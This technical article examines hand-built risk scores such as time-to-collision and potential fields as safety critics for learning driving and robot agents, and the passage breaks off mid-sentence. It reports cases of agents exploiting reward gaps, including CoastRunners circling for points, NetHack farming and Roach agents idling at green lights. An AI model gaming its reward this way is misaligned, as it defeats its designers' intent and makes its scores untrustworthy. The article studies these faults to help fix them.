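# Hand-engineered risk scores as safety critics, and their blind spots

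## What a risk score does when a machine is learning

A risk score is a number that indicates how dangerous a situation, an action or a planned movement is. The best known in road traffic is time-to-collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current velocity. Developers now build risk scores into machines that learn to drive, fly or handle objects. The machine adjusts its behaviour to the score over many thousands of trials, so it also learns from any error in the formula.

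A safety critic is any risk score that developers use to reward, block or select what a learning system does. In a hand-engineered score, people set the formula, thresholds and weights. A learned safety critic is a model, usually a neural network, that developers train on examples of failure to predict future failure. Either kind can have a blind spot, a set of dangerous behaviours that it rates as safe or the same as safe ones.

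### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each of a series of short time steps, the learner, or agent, receives a description of the present state s of its environment (for a car, perhaps its speed and the positions of nearby vehicles) and selects an action a, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward r. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

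How they add up needs a definition, since a reward now and a reward in a minute need not count equally. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected value of the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, matters for safety because it determines how much a future crash counts in the present return. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and a crash lies ten seconds ahead. With γ = 0.99, the crash penalty counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its full size. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003 per cent, so the agent has practically no reason to avoid the crash yet.

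### Four uses of a risk score

Many developers add the risk score to the reward, which is known as shaping. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest safety reward for driving as a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Under that rule a drive full of near-collisions earns as much as a careful one, so designers add a term that responds before contact. *LA-RL* (2025), a system for highway driving, adds a TTC term to its collision penalty. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists other choices, among them the distance to close obstacles and the interval between the car's leaving a conflict area and another vehicle's arriving there. The safety part then joins the rest of the reward, often in a weighted sum:

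r = w₁ · safety + w₂ · progress + w₃ · comfort + w₄ · traffic rules

In such a sum, the score penalizes danger but doesn't rule out any action. Depending on the weights, enough progress can outweigh the penalty for a collision.

Gating is stricter. The agent proposes an action, a separate program computes the score, and if the score crosses a threshold, the program blocks the action or substitutes another. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances on the road, works as a layer of this kind on top of a car's planner, as Abouelazm and colleagues explain. A shield is a gate that engineers compute from a model of the environment and a written safety rule. The agent cannot get a blocked action through a gate by making more progress toward its goal. But the gate does not discourage any action on the permitted side of the threshold, so the agent may settle just short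 of it.

A score can also be used to choose among plans. The planner generates candidate trajectories, the score ranks them, and the car follows the top one. Rulebooks, which Abouelazm and colleagues recommend as a replacement for weighted sums, rank actions by a prioritised list of rules and are used to search for the action that violates them least. Picking the best of a large batch is a form of optimisation, even when nothing is being learned. The more candidates the planner generates, the more likely it is that one of them gets its rank from an error in the score.

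Finally, a risk score can supply the labels from which another model learns. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving, sorts events into unsafe, near-miss and safe by the lowest TTC in each episode, with limits at 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) rates planned trajectories against "ground truth" risk labels that are themselves the output of a modelled risk field. A network that learns from such labels inherits the formula's omissions, which are then harder to find because nobody can read the formula off the trained network.

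Real systems combine these uses. *ExploreVLA* (2026) trains a driving model with a benchmark's score as the reward, and adds a bonus for unfamiliar manoeuvres only if they meet a safety threshold.

### Why people write the formula by hand

A designer would like to know the probability that the present situation will soon end in a collision. Estimating it directly takes crash data, and crashes are rare. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), put the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Lesser crashes happen more often, but Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, point out that even large studies of ordinary drivers capture few crashes and near-crashes in millions of recorded miles. A recorded crash also doesn't show how dangerous each moment before it was, because the label "crash" applies equally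 to the frame at impact and to the frame several seconds earlier.

A formula avoids the shortage. Kinematic measures such as TTC need no training data, take little computation and have a clear physical meaning, as Li and colleagues acknowledge although they criticise these measures. An engineer can also inspect the formula and calculate its value for any situation by hand, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

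These scores rely on assumptions that stay fixed even when traffic changes. Li and colleagues argue that such measures become unreliable when road users accelerate, steer or react to one another, and so produce false alarms, missed hazards and late warnings. The numbers in a hand-engineered score may also have been tuned rather than derived from first principles. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their published driving rewards. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

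### Four kinds of blind spot

The term "blind spot" already had a meaning in this field. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, used it for situations that look identical to the agent but call for different actions. Their example is a car whose training simulator contained no ambulances, and which therefore keeps driving when it should pull over. The blind spots of a risk score are a separate matter. A car may detect the ambulance perfectly well and still lose nothing by blocking its way, if no term in the score concerns ambulances. They come in four kinds, each with its own cause:

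- A quantity left out. A fixed collision penalty ignores speed, so a scrape in a car park costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at 60 km/h.
- A flat region. A penalty that starts when TTC drops below 3 seconds gives the same zero to a car 4 seconds from impact and to one 40 seconds away.
- A false assumption about what others will do. TTC presumes constant velocity, and the van ahead brakes hard a moment after the calculation.
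- A difference between the motion that the program scores and the motion that the planner requested or the car executes. The score rates a neat lane change, and on a wet road the car slides wide of it.

Knox and colleagues state that a reward with no term for an outcome does not change with that outcome. This holds even when the designer cares a great deal about the outcome but took it for granted.

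Risk scores with thresholds tend to have flat regions, and thresholds are hard to avoid. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that time-based measures count only colliding vehicles as critical and need a threshold to classify even those. In one version of the traffic model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an agent with more than 5 metres of clearance and a TTC above 6 seconds received no safety label. Most agents fell into that group. When the researchers then steered the model towards safer driving, the measured response was 0.21 with an uncertainty of 0.22, so it could not be distinguished from zero. With a gradual cut-off, the response was clearly positive, at 0.66. The two figures come from different sets of agents, so the size of the difference means little.

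As for false assumptions, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that TTC can underestimate risk when vehicles accelerate or brake. Warnings would often be useful at those moments. This gap could also be called an omission, since the formula lacks an acceleration term, but the distinction still helps in choosing a repair. A missing quantity calls for a new term, a flat region for a different curve, and a false assumption for a better prediction of what other people will do. None of these repairs fixes a mismatch of motions, because the formula may be right about a movement that never happens.

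### Why optimisation finds the gaps

Let x stand for the aspects of driving that the risk score measures and y for an aspect that it omits. In simplified form, the agent maximises

G(x, y) = progress(x, y) − w · risk(x)

Changing y does not change the risk term, so the slope of G along y is the slope of progress alone. Training therefore pushes the policy along y for as long as progress improves, regardless of the real danger. The same happens within a region where the risk score is flat. If a careful driver would wait for 40 seconds to spare, but cutting in with 4 saves a little time, the return rises by the value of that time with no added risk penalty.

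An agent can exploit a score through simple trial and error, without any cunning. It tries variations, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, several of this type. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, agents trained on the game's score, which rewards killing monsters and collecting gold as well as descending. Many of the high scorers stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. According to the paper, the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

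Their best known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also score points by hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues conclude that one cannot judge a reward without considering its environment, since the same scoring rule might have been harmless on a track with no lagoon. A gap in a risk score's formula can likewise be harmless for years, until someone trains an agent in a setting where exploiting the gap increases its reward.

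Shaping is especially risky because a shaping term usually describes how to behave rather than what to achieve. Some ways of adding such terms guarantee policy invariance, which means that the extra term doesn't change which policies are best. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers, 13 of which clearly used shaping. They closely examined eight of those 13, and none discussed such a guarantee.

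### Three grades of evidence

Some gaps have been shown only by working through the formula to find a bad behaviour that gets a good score. Knox and colleagues did this for nine published driving rewards. They calculated the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, although one of the nine was written for a racing game. The calculation proves that the formula is wrong, but it doesn't show whether any agent would ever learn the behaviour.

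Testers can go further and produce the failure in a simulator or on a track, by building situations until they find one in which the risk score stays low and the car crashes. Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for checking rewards in the literature, and suggest automatically generating critical scenarios as a starting point. A failure found this way can really occur, but because testers searched for it, it is little evidence of how often an agent would get there on its own.

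The strongest evidence is exploitation, meaning a measured shift of an optimised agent into a blind spot, with no implication of intent. Showing it requires a comparison, such as between the same agent before and after training on the score. Bad driving alone is not enough, because the agent may simply have learned poorly. To distinguish poor learning from a faulty reward, Knox and colleagues propose comparing the return of the observed drive with that of a version changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the worse drive has the higher return, the reward is probably at fault.

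Some driving studies have measured the general mechanism. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a comparison agent whose reward consisted only of penalties converged to near-zero speed. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*, an early version of the model raised its speed score by making most of the steered vehicles stall. In both cases vehicles failed to get anywhere, which is less worrying than a danger that the score rates as safe. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the papers they reviewed. They attribute this to designers tuning by trial and error, who would notice such a loophole and patch it before publication. If so, the absence of such loopholes is weak evidence that the finished formulas are sound, because this tuning removes only the failures that somebody noticed.

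### Verifiability and coverage

Verifiability is one of two properties that matter when comparing a written score with a learned one. It is how far one can prove or check what the critic will output over a stated set of situations. For example, school algebra shows that a penalty starting below a time-to-collision (TTC) of 3 seconds applies to every pair of approaching cars whose gap is smaller than their closing speed multiplied by 3 seconds. Proving a comparable statement about a neural network requires bounding its output over the whole range of inputs, which is a much harder calculation.

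Coverage is the share of real dangers that the critic detects in time to act. It combines recall (the share of dangerous events that trigger a warning) with lead time, two of the measures Li and colleagues use to judge risk scores as warning systems. They also use precision, the share of warnings that concern a real danger. Coverage has to be considered together with precision, because a critic that warned constantly would have perfect coverage but be useless.

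A critic can be verifiable without having coverage. The fixed collision penalty is about as verifiable as a score can be, but its coverage is zero because it registers danger only at the moment of impact.

A proof that a system obeys a safety rule does not show that the rule is adequate. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes a safety rule as a constraint, c ≤ 0, and distinguishes three levels of enforcement: the system satisfies the constraint at every step, satisfies it with at least a stated probability, or merely receives a penalty for breaking it. A gate can in principle reach the strongest level, while a shaping term normally offers the weakest. Brunke and colleagues stress that the guarantee at every level rests on the assumptions in the mathematical description of the problem. Engineers might prove, given a correct model of the brakes, that a car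 will never come within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead. Whether 10 metres is enough at 120 km/h depends on roads, tyres and other drivers, and finding out takes evidence from real crashes and near-crashes. The scarcity of that evidence was one reason for writing the rule by hand.

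## Time-to-collision in the rewards of driving agents

Hayward's measure belongs to a family that traffic engineers call surrogate safety measures: quantities they can observe in ordinary traffic and use in place of crash counts. For one car following another in the same lane, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = gap / (v_follower − v_leader) if the follower is faster

TTC = ∞ otherwise

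A car travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s, has a time-to-collision (TTC) of 4 seconds. If the follower is no faster than the leader, they would never collide at constant speeds, so TTC is infinite however small the gap. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula mainly predicts rear-end collisions. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems use a similar ratio, called tau.

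### A reward fitted to human driving

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to follow another car. Ten times a second it chose an acceleration on the basis of its own speed, the gap and the difference in speed. The reward was a sum of three terms with equal weights:

r = F_TTC + F_headway − F_jerk

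The first term is the safety critic:

F_TTC = log(TTC/7) if TTC is between 0 and 7 seconds, and 0 otherwise

The time-to-collision (TTC) term is zero at 7 seconds, −0.69 at 3.5 seconds and −1.95 at 1 second, and it falls without limit as TTC approaches zero. Earlier studies had put the danger limit anywhere from 1.5 to 5 seconds, so Zhu and colleagues based theirs on traffic data. They extracted 1,341 car-following episodes from 45 minutes of video-tracked traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco in April 2005, and found that a tenth of the TTC values were below 7 seconds.

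The second term depends on time headway, the time between the leader and the follower passing the same point on the road. Zhu and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve (a bell curve with a long right-hand tail) to the recorded drivers' headways and used the height of the curve as the reward. The reward peaks at about 0.65 for a headway near 1.3 seconds. The third term penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because passengers find it uncomfortable.

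The trained agent followed the recorded lead vehicles in simulation. Its lowest TTC fell under 5 seconds in about 8 per cent of episodes, compared with nearly 35 per cent for the human drivers. Its headway always stayed between 1 and 2 seconds, while the humans' headways ranged from almost zero to 6 seconds.

These results are good, but they measure quantities that the reward itself contained, so they show that the training worked and are weaker evidence about crashes. The average reward after training was about 0.64 per step, almost exactly the maximum of the headway term. The TTC penalty was therefore close to zero most of the time, and the agent earned nearly all its reward by keeping a human-like distance. Zhu and colleagues don't report an agent trained on TTC without the headway term, so the experiment can't show what TTC alone would have produced.

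### The same term in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this kind of term, with lower limits. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, set the limit at 4 seconds and replaced the logarithm with a square:

F_TTC = (TTC/4)² − 1 if TTC is below 4 seconds, and 0 otherwise

This version never falls below −1, so actual collisions need a separate, much larger penalty. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) reuses the formula and its parameters for motorway traffic.

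*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) also keeps the logarithm, using log(TTC/2) when TTC is below 2 seconds. It uses the 2019 headway curve with its original parameters, so its simulated city car learns its following distance from those 45 minutes of traffic on a Californian motorway.

### Two cars ten metres apart

Suppose that two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 10 metres between them. Their speeds match, so TTC is infinite and all three penalties are zero. Now the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower does the same one second later. During that second, the closing speed after t seconds is 8t and the gap is 10 − 4t², which gives

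TTC = (10 − 4t²) / 8t

TTC drops below 7 seconds about 0.18 seconds after the leader begins to brake. After one second, the gap is 6 metres and the follower is 8 m/s faster. Both cars then brake equally, so the speed difference stays at 8 m/s and the cars collide 0.75 seconds later, 1.75 seconds after the leader began to brake.

When TTC was 7 seconds, contact was actually 1.57 seconds away. The formula assumes constant speeds, but the leader was slowing by 8 m/s every second. By then the follower also had very little time left to prevent the crash. If both cars brake equally hard, the follower travels an extra 30 metres for each second it delays, so a 10-metre gap allows a delay of one third of a second.

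| Penalty term | Value at TTC = 5 s | at 3 s | at 1 s | Time from the leader's braking to the first penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(TTC/7) | −0.34 | −0.85 | −1.95 | 0.18 s |
| (TTC/4)² − 1 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.94 | 0.30 s |
| log(TTC/2) | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.55 s |

With the 2-second limit, the first penalty arrives after the last moment at which braking at 8 m/s² could have avoided contact.

In principle, an agent could learn from TTC alone to keep its distance, even if tailgating itself draws no penalty. If lead vehicles in training often brake hard, a short gap is soon followed by heavy penalties. Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a penalty one second ahead kept about 90 per cent of its weight.

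But it would have to encounter hard braking in training. In the Interstate 80 recordings, the followers' acceleration and braking stayed within 3 m/s². Kumar and colleagues criticise recorded data for this lack of emergencies, and added simulated leaders to their training data. Their agents coped with test situations that included sudden harsh braking by the leader.

Their system had a second safeguard, because they expected that even a fully trained agent might sometimes act dangerously. A gate applied full braking whenever the gap fell below a safe distance, which it calculated from both cars' speeds and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. For two cars at 30 m/s, that distance is 45 metres, so at a gap of 10 metres the gate would brake even though the TTC penalty was still zero. The good test results therefore can't be credited to the reward alone.

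The tailgating example is a calculation about the formula. None of these studies reports an agent that moved into the gap.

### How a headway term helps

Headway depends on distance and the follower's speed, not the leader's. If the leading car is 5 metres long, the follower's front bumper in the example is 15 metres behind the leader's, which at 30 m/s is a headway of 0.5 seconds. On the 2019 curve, that earns about 0.07 per step, against a maximum of about 0.66. The tailgater loses roughly nine tenths of the available headway reward at every step, even before either car brakes.

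At the favoured headway of 1.3 seconds, the gap between the bumpers would be 34 metres. If the leader brakes as before and the follower again reacts a second late, the follower closes 30 metres of that gap and stops 4 metres behind the leader.

That margin is partly luck, because the curve peaks at the distance people most often kept, not at one derived from braking physics. The 2019 agent could not have braked as the example requires, since its strongest braking was 3 m/s². It would have needed 150 metres to stop from 30 m/s, while a leader braking at 8 m/s² needs 56. Starting 34 metres behind, it would have crashed however quickly it reacted, and nothing in the recorded traffic would have revealed this.

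Time headway also fails in queues, because it grows without limit as the follower's speed approaches zero. Kumar and colleagues therefore reward keeping a set distance instead, equal to 2 metres plus how far the car travels in 1.5 seconds at its current speed. The reward drops faster when the car is too close than when it is too far back.

Longer gaps between vehicles reduce a road's capacity, which gives designers a reason to shorten them. In the 2026 motorway study, Kumar and colleagues found that simulated capacity fell from 1,773 to 1,508 vehicles an hour when most vehicles kept a time gap of 2 seconds instead of 1.

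Results from Braoui and colleagues show that TTC has little to do with following distance. They trained one agent for fast driving and another for comfort, and tested each in 25 simulated trips without a collision. The comfort agent's average headway was 6.4 seconds, more than double the fast agent's 3.0. Their average TTCs were almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.6 seconds, so the two agents would seem equally cautious if judged by TTC alone.

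### Collisions from the side

Conventional TTC treats traffic as movement along a line. To test what this omits, Behera and colleagues simulated a lorry with a semitrailer cutting in front of a car. In one run, conventional TTC at first indicated a collision, but from about 16.4 seconds it indicated none, because it calculated that the two vehicles would pass through the same stretch of road at different times. The trailer struck the side of the car at 18 seconds. In a simulated roundabout, where the trailer swung into the next lane, conventional TTC gave no warning.

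Two-dimensional TTC fixes part of this. It calculates when the vehicles would meet lengthwise and checks whether they would overlap sideways then. It also calculates when they would meet sideways, checks for lengthwise overlap, and takes the shorter of the two times. An earlier version assumed that both vehicles pointed the same way, but Behera and colleagues allowed for different headings and for the bend between lorry and trailer.

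The comparison used 30 simulated cut-ins, half ending in a sideswipe and half in a rear-end collision. All versions predicted that a collision would occur. The new measure identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes as sideswipes, and the earlier one identified 7. At 1.38 seconds before impact, a typical driver's response time, the new measure's average error in timing the sideswipes was about 10 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier one.

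Behera and colleagues also tried a version that assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed. In the tailgating example, such a formula would give a TTC of about 1.6 seconds as soon as the leader braked. Before that it would still give infinity, as would any two-dimensional version, because the gap is not closing. The acceleration term helped little in their cut-ins. At the same 1.38 seconds before impact, the average error for sideswipes was slightly larger, at 12 per cent, and noise in the estimated acceleration made the predictions fluctuate.

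This evidence is stronger than a calculation, because the simulator produced contacts that conventional TTC missed. But the researchers scripted the movements that led to those contacts. Behera and colleagues leave to future work closed-loop use, in which a vehicle acts on the measure and so changes what happens next. It is still unknown how an agent trained on two-dimensional TTC would behave.

### Dividing by the absolute difference in speed

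Some rewards contain a simpler mistake. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, trained a roadside computer to steer several cars through a junction. For each pair of nearby cars, their reward computes TTC as the distance divided by |v_i − v_j|, the absolute difference in velocity, and subtracts 2·exp(−TTC/3).

This penalty has no threshold, so it avoids the flat region above 4 or 7 seconds. But the absolute value makes a growing gap look the same as a shrinking one. Suppose a car is doing 10 m/s, 10 metres behind another doing 15 m/s. The gap is growing, so the correct TTC is infinite. The formula gives 2 seconds and a penalty of about 1.03, the same as if the cars were closing at 5 m/s. If the rear car slows to 5 m/s to open the gap faster, the penalty rises to 1.43.

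The opposite error may also occur, depending on what v stands for. If v is speed without direction, two cars approaching a junction on crossing roads at 10 m/s each have a speed difference of zero, so the penalty vanishes when it is needed for junction control. If v is a velocity with a direction, only the first error remains.

Neither error seems to have ruined the controller. Yu and colleagues simulated 2,000 passages by the controlled cars at three Japanese junctions, and recorded fewer conflicts than with either of two conventional driving systems. Other terms in the reward, such as the collision penalty, may have compensated for the errors. The errors are in the published formula, and these results do not show an agent exploiting them.

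An older study, *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020), used the same ratio to reward an adversarial agent for attacking a simulated car that ran Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The agent received 1/TTC at each step, with TTC again calculated from the absolute difference in speed, and 100 points for a crash.

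When the agent controlled the weather as well as another vehicle, it chose dense fog. Apollo could no longer read the traffic light, and stopped. When the agent controlled only the other vehicle's speed, it moved that vehicle out of Apollo's path, waited until Apollo's car was right behind, and reversed into it. Testers would want to know about both weaknesses, but Cho and Behl don't show that either result depends on the error in the formula.

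### Eight checks for a driving reward

A designer could find many of these faults before training anything. Knox and colleagues based their review of driving rewards on eight checks that can be done at that stage. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. They examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly with the help of the original researchers.

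| Check | What to look for | Result for the published driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Order of preference | A worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same | All 9 failed |
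| Learnable loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatantly catastrophic case; one milder one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the agent drove acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process |
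| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discounting, time step or end of an episode | 9 of 10 papers |

TTC and headway terms fall under the first check, since both describe how to drive. Knox and colleagues warn that such advice can be wrong in particular situations. One published reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The milder loophole in the table came from a racing game, where cars failed to take the best line because they received reward for staying in the middle of the track.

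The second and third checks need only arithmetic. Imagine a reward of 1 point per kilometre and −5 for a collision. On a 20-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 10 − 5 = 5, and a parked car earns nothing, so the reward favours the crash. Raising the penalty to 50 reverses the order, since the crash now totals −40. To find the tolerance of risk, one looks for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving is worth as much as parking:

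20p − 40(1 − p) = 0

The answer is p = 2/3, or two completed trips for every crash. That is one crash every 50 kilometres, counting the half-finished trip. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17.

The test also applies to newer rewards. Yu and colleagues give 100 points when all the controlled cars get through the junction and deduct 50 for a collision. On those two terms alone, a controller that succeeded in one attempt out of three and caused a collision in the other two would average zero, the same as one that never let a car move.

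One objection is that a realistic collision penalty would stop an agent from learning. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if the penalty is large enough, its best policy is to stand still. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the agent improves, until it reflects the risk that people would accept.

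### CaRL's simpler reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, propose to drop most of the advice. Their agent earns reward only for the percentage of the route it completes in each time step:

reward = route progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a certain rule, such as the speed limit, and smaller while the car breaks that rule. A serious infraction such as a collision ends the episode, so the agent loses any reward it could have received on the rest of the route. T is a small final deduction of 1 point for a collision or for running a red light.

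A TTC limit can be added to this scheme as another factor. Multiplication would stop an agent from making up for a low TTC with comfort or good lane position, but it would not penalize the tailgater in the example, whose TTC factor would stay at 1 until the leader braked.

The comparison was with Roach, a widely used driving agent whose reward sums terms for speed, position and orientation. The speed term compares the car's speed with a target, which is zero at a red light, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward there. Jaeger and colleagues found that some agents learned to wait through the green light too, because another long red phase would soon follow. Many of them eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down when approaching green lights.

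This is a clear observed case of agents exploiting a hand-written driving reward, which Knox and colleagues had not found in the earlier literature. But the exploited term concerned speed, and the result was a car that stood still. Braoui and colleagues describe a case more closely related to safety. They first penalised their agent for failing to brake within set distances of red lights and pedestrian crossings. Long distances made it stop too early, while shorter ones let it avoid the penalty entirely and learn to break the rules. They give no figures for this. They solved the problem by placing an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, so that the ordinary car-following terms applied.

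CaRL's results come from CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes with staged emergencies. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Jaeger and colleagues varied the size of the batches of experience from which the agent learns at each update:

| Reward | Driving score, batches of 256 | Driving score, batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
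| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's detailed reward helped when batches were small, but with large batches, agents trained on it got stuck not driving on many routes, where they still earned high rewards for position and orientation. Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. CaRL trained on 300 million samples, 30 times more than earlier work on this simulator, and reached a score of 64. A system of hand-written rules scored 73, but it had information about each staged emergency that no real car would have.

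CaRL's reward nevertheless fails the second of Knox and colleagues' checks. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that policies early in training would not be penalized for starting to drive. The best policy under this reward still finishes every route without a collision, for 100 points. But a policy that crashes halfway on one route in ten averages 94.9, and an operator could not tell from that average that the car should be kept off the road.

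## Potential fields as a measure of driving risk

Time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite for a car that follows ten metres behind another at the same speed, but an artificial potential field reflects how close the cars are. It assigns a value to every position, like the height of a landscape in which obstacles are hills and the goal is the lowest point. Engineers first used these fields to steer robots, and many now use the value as a risk score.

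### Khatib's field of forces

Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, wanted robot arms to react to obstacles without waiting for a path planner, which was usually far slower than the arm itself. The field adds an attraction towards the goal and a repulsion from each obstacle:

U = ½k·D² + Σ ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²

D is the distance to the goal, ρ is the shortest distance to an obstacle, and the engineer chooses the constants k and η. The repulsion applies only where ρ is below the cut-off ρ₀, and it grows without limit as the arm nears the obstacle's surface. Khatib advised choosing ρ₀ based on the arm's speed and braking ability. The robot moves in the direction that U falls most steeply, as a ball rolls downhill. In demonstrations, an industrial arm with a camera used this method to avoid moving obstacles.

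Khatib acknowledged that in cluttered surroundings the arm could come to rest before reaching its goal. This happens at a local minimum, a dip in the landscape where attraction and repulsion cancel. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, listed four failures that they considered inherent in the method:

- The robot enters a dead end, such as a U-shaped obstacle, and stays in the local minimum there.
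- At a doorway, the repulsion from the two posts adds up to a force pointing straight back, and the robot may turn away from an opening that it could pass through.
- Beside a wall, a small irregularity sets the robot swinging from side to side.
- In a narrow corridor the swinging is worse, because both walls push.

Koren and Borenstein tested potential fields on a 125-kilogram robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. They switched off its sensors and entered the obstacles into its map by hand to make every run repeatable. In a narrow corridor, a sudden change in width set off swings that ended in a collision. Their equations show that instability becomes more likely with higher speed, slower steering and longer delays between measurements. With their settings, a robot moving twice as fast needs a corridor about 26 per cent wider to stay stable. They abandoned potential fields and warned that simulations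 and slow robots hide the problem.

*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* builds the potential field from harmonic functions, which have no local minima between the obstacles, but it requires a known environment. *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (Bahati, Bena and colleagues, 2025) uses related equations to compute a safety filter that keeps a greater distance from more dangerous obstacles. Its safety guarantee assumes a correct model of the surroundings.

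### When the field only scores

If a field only rates a separate agent's plans, the steering oscillations largely disappear, because the field no longer steers the car. A gate could still cause milder oscillations by blocking an action, allowing it when the score falls, and then blocking it again.

A robot that follows a potential field's slope gets stuck in local minima because it responds only to the slope at its current position. A reinforcement learning agent maximises its total reward over the whole trip, so it can learn to cross a high-penalty stretch to reach the reward beyond it. But if the field's total penalty along every route exceeds the reward for arriving, stopping is the best policy, and better training will only make the agent stop more reliably.

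Adding the scores of several obstacles can give a passable gap a high risk score. Suppose a point midway between two parked vans scores 0.4 for each van. The sum is 0.8, the same as for a point very close to a single van, even if a car fits through the gap easily.

### Fields for traffic

Obstacles on a road can move, so the potential field around them should depend on their motion. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes driving safety field theory, in which every vehicle, obstacle and road boundary exerts a repulsion that decays with distance and depends on relative motion. The same survey covers the Driver's Risk Field, which represents the danger that drivers perceive. Drivers tend to overestimate the risk from vehicles on a collision course and underestimate it from vehicles in adjacent lanes. A score fitted to their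 perceptions would therefore be too low for the vehicles that matter in a lane change.

Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* that plain potential fields rate all sides of a car as equally dangerous, regardless of where it is going. They add a lopsided field that extends ahead of a faster vehicle and behind a slower one. The factor that shapes this field uses only the sign of the speed difference, so it is the same for a car closing at 1 m/s and one closing at 20 m/s. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*, instead centre the field on each vehicle's predicted future positions and widen it where the prediction is uncertain. They note that risk fields in general still need to be calibrated on large amounts of ordinary driving, and that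 they take little account of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

### The risk formula of a motorway agent

*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one field both as a gate and in the reward. Its agent drives on a simulated three-lane motorway and has two policies. About once a second, a planning policy picks a lane and a target point in it, and a fixed routine draws a smooth path of g points to the target. Ten times a second, a control policy sets the steering and acceleration.

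The risk score K of a path is

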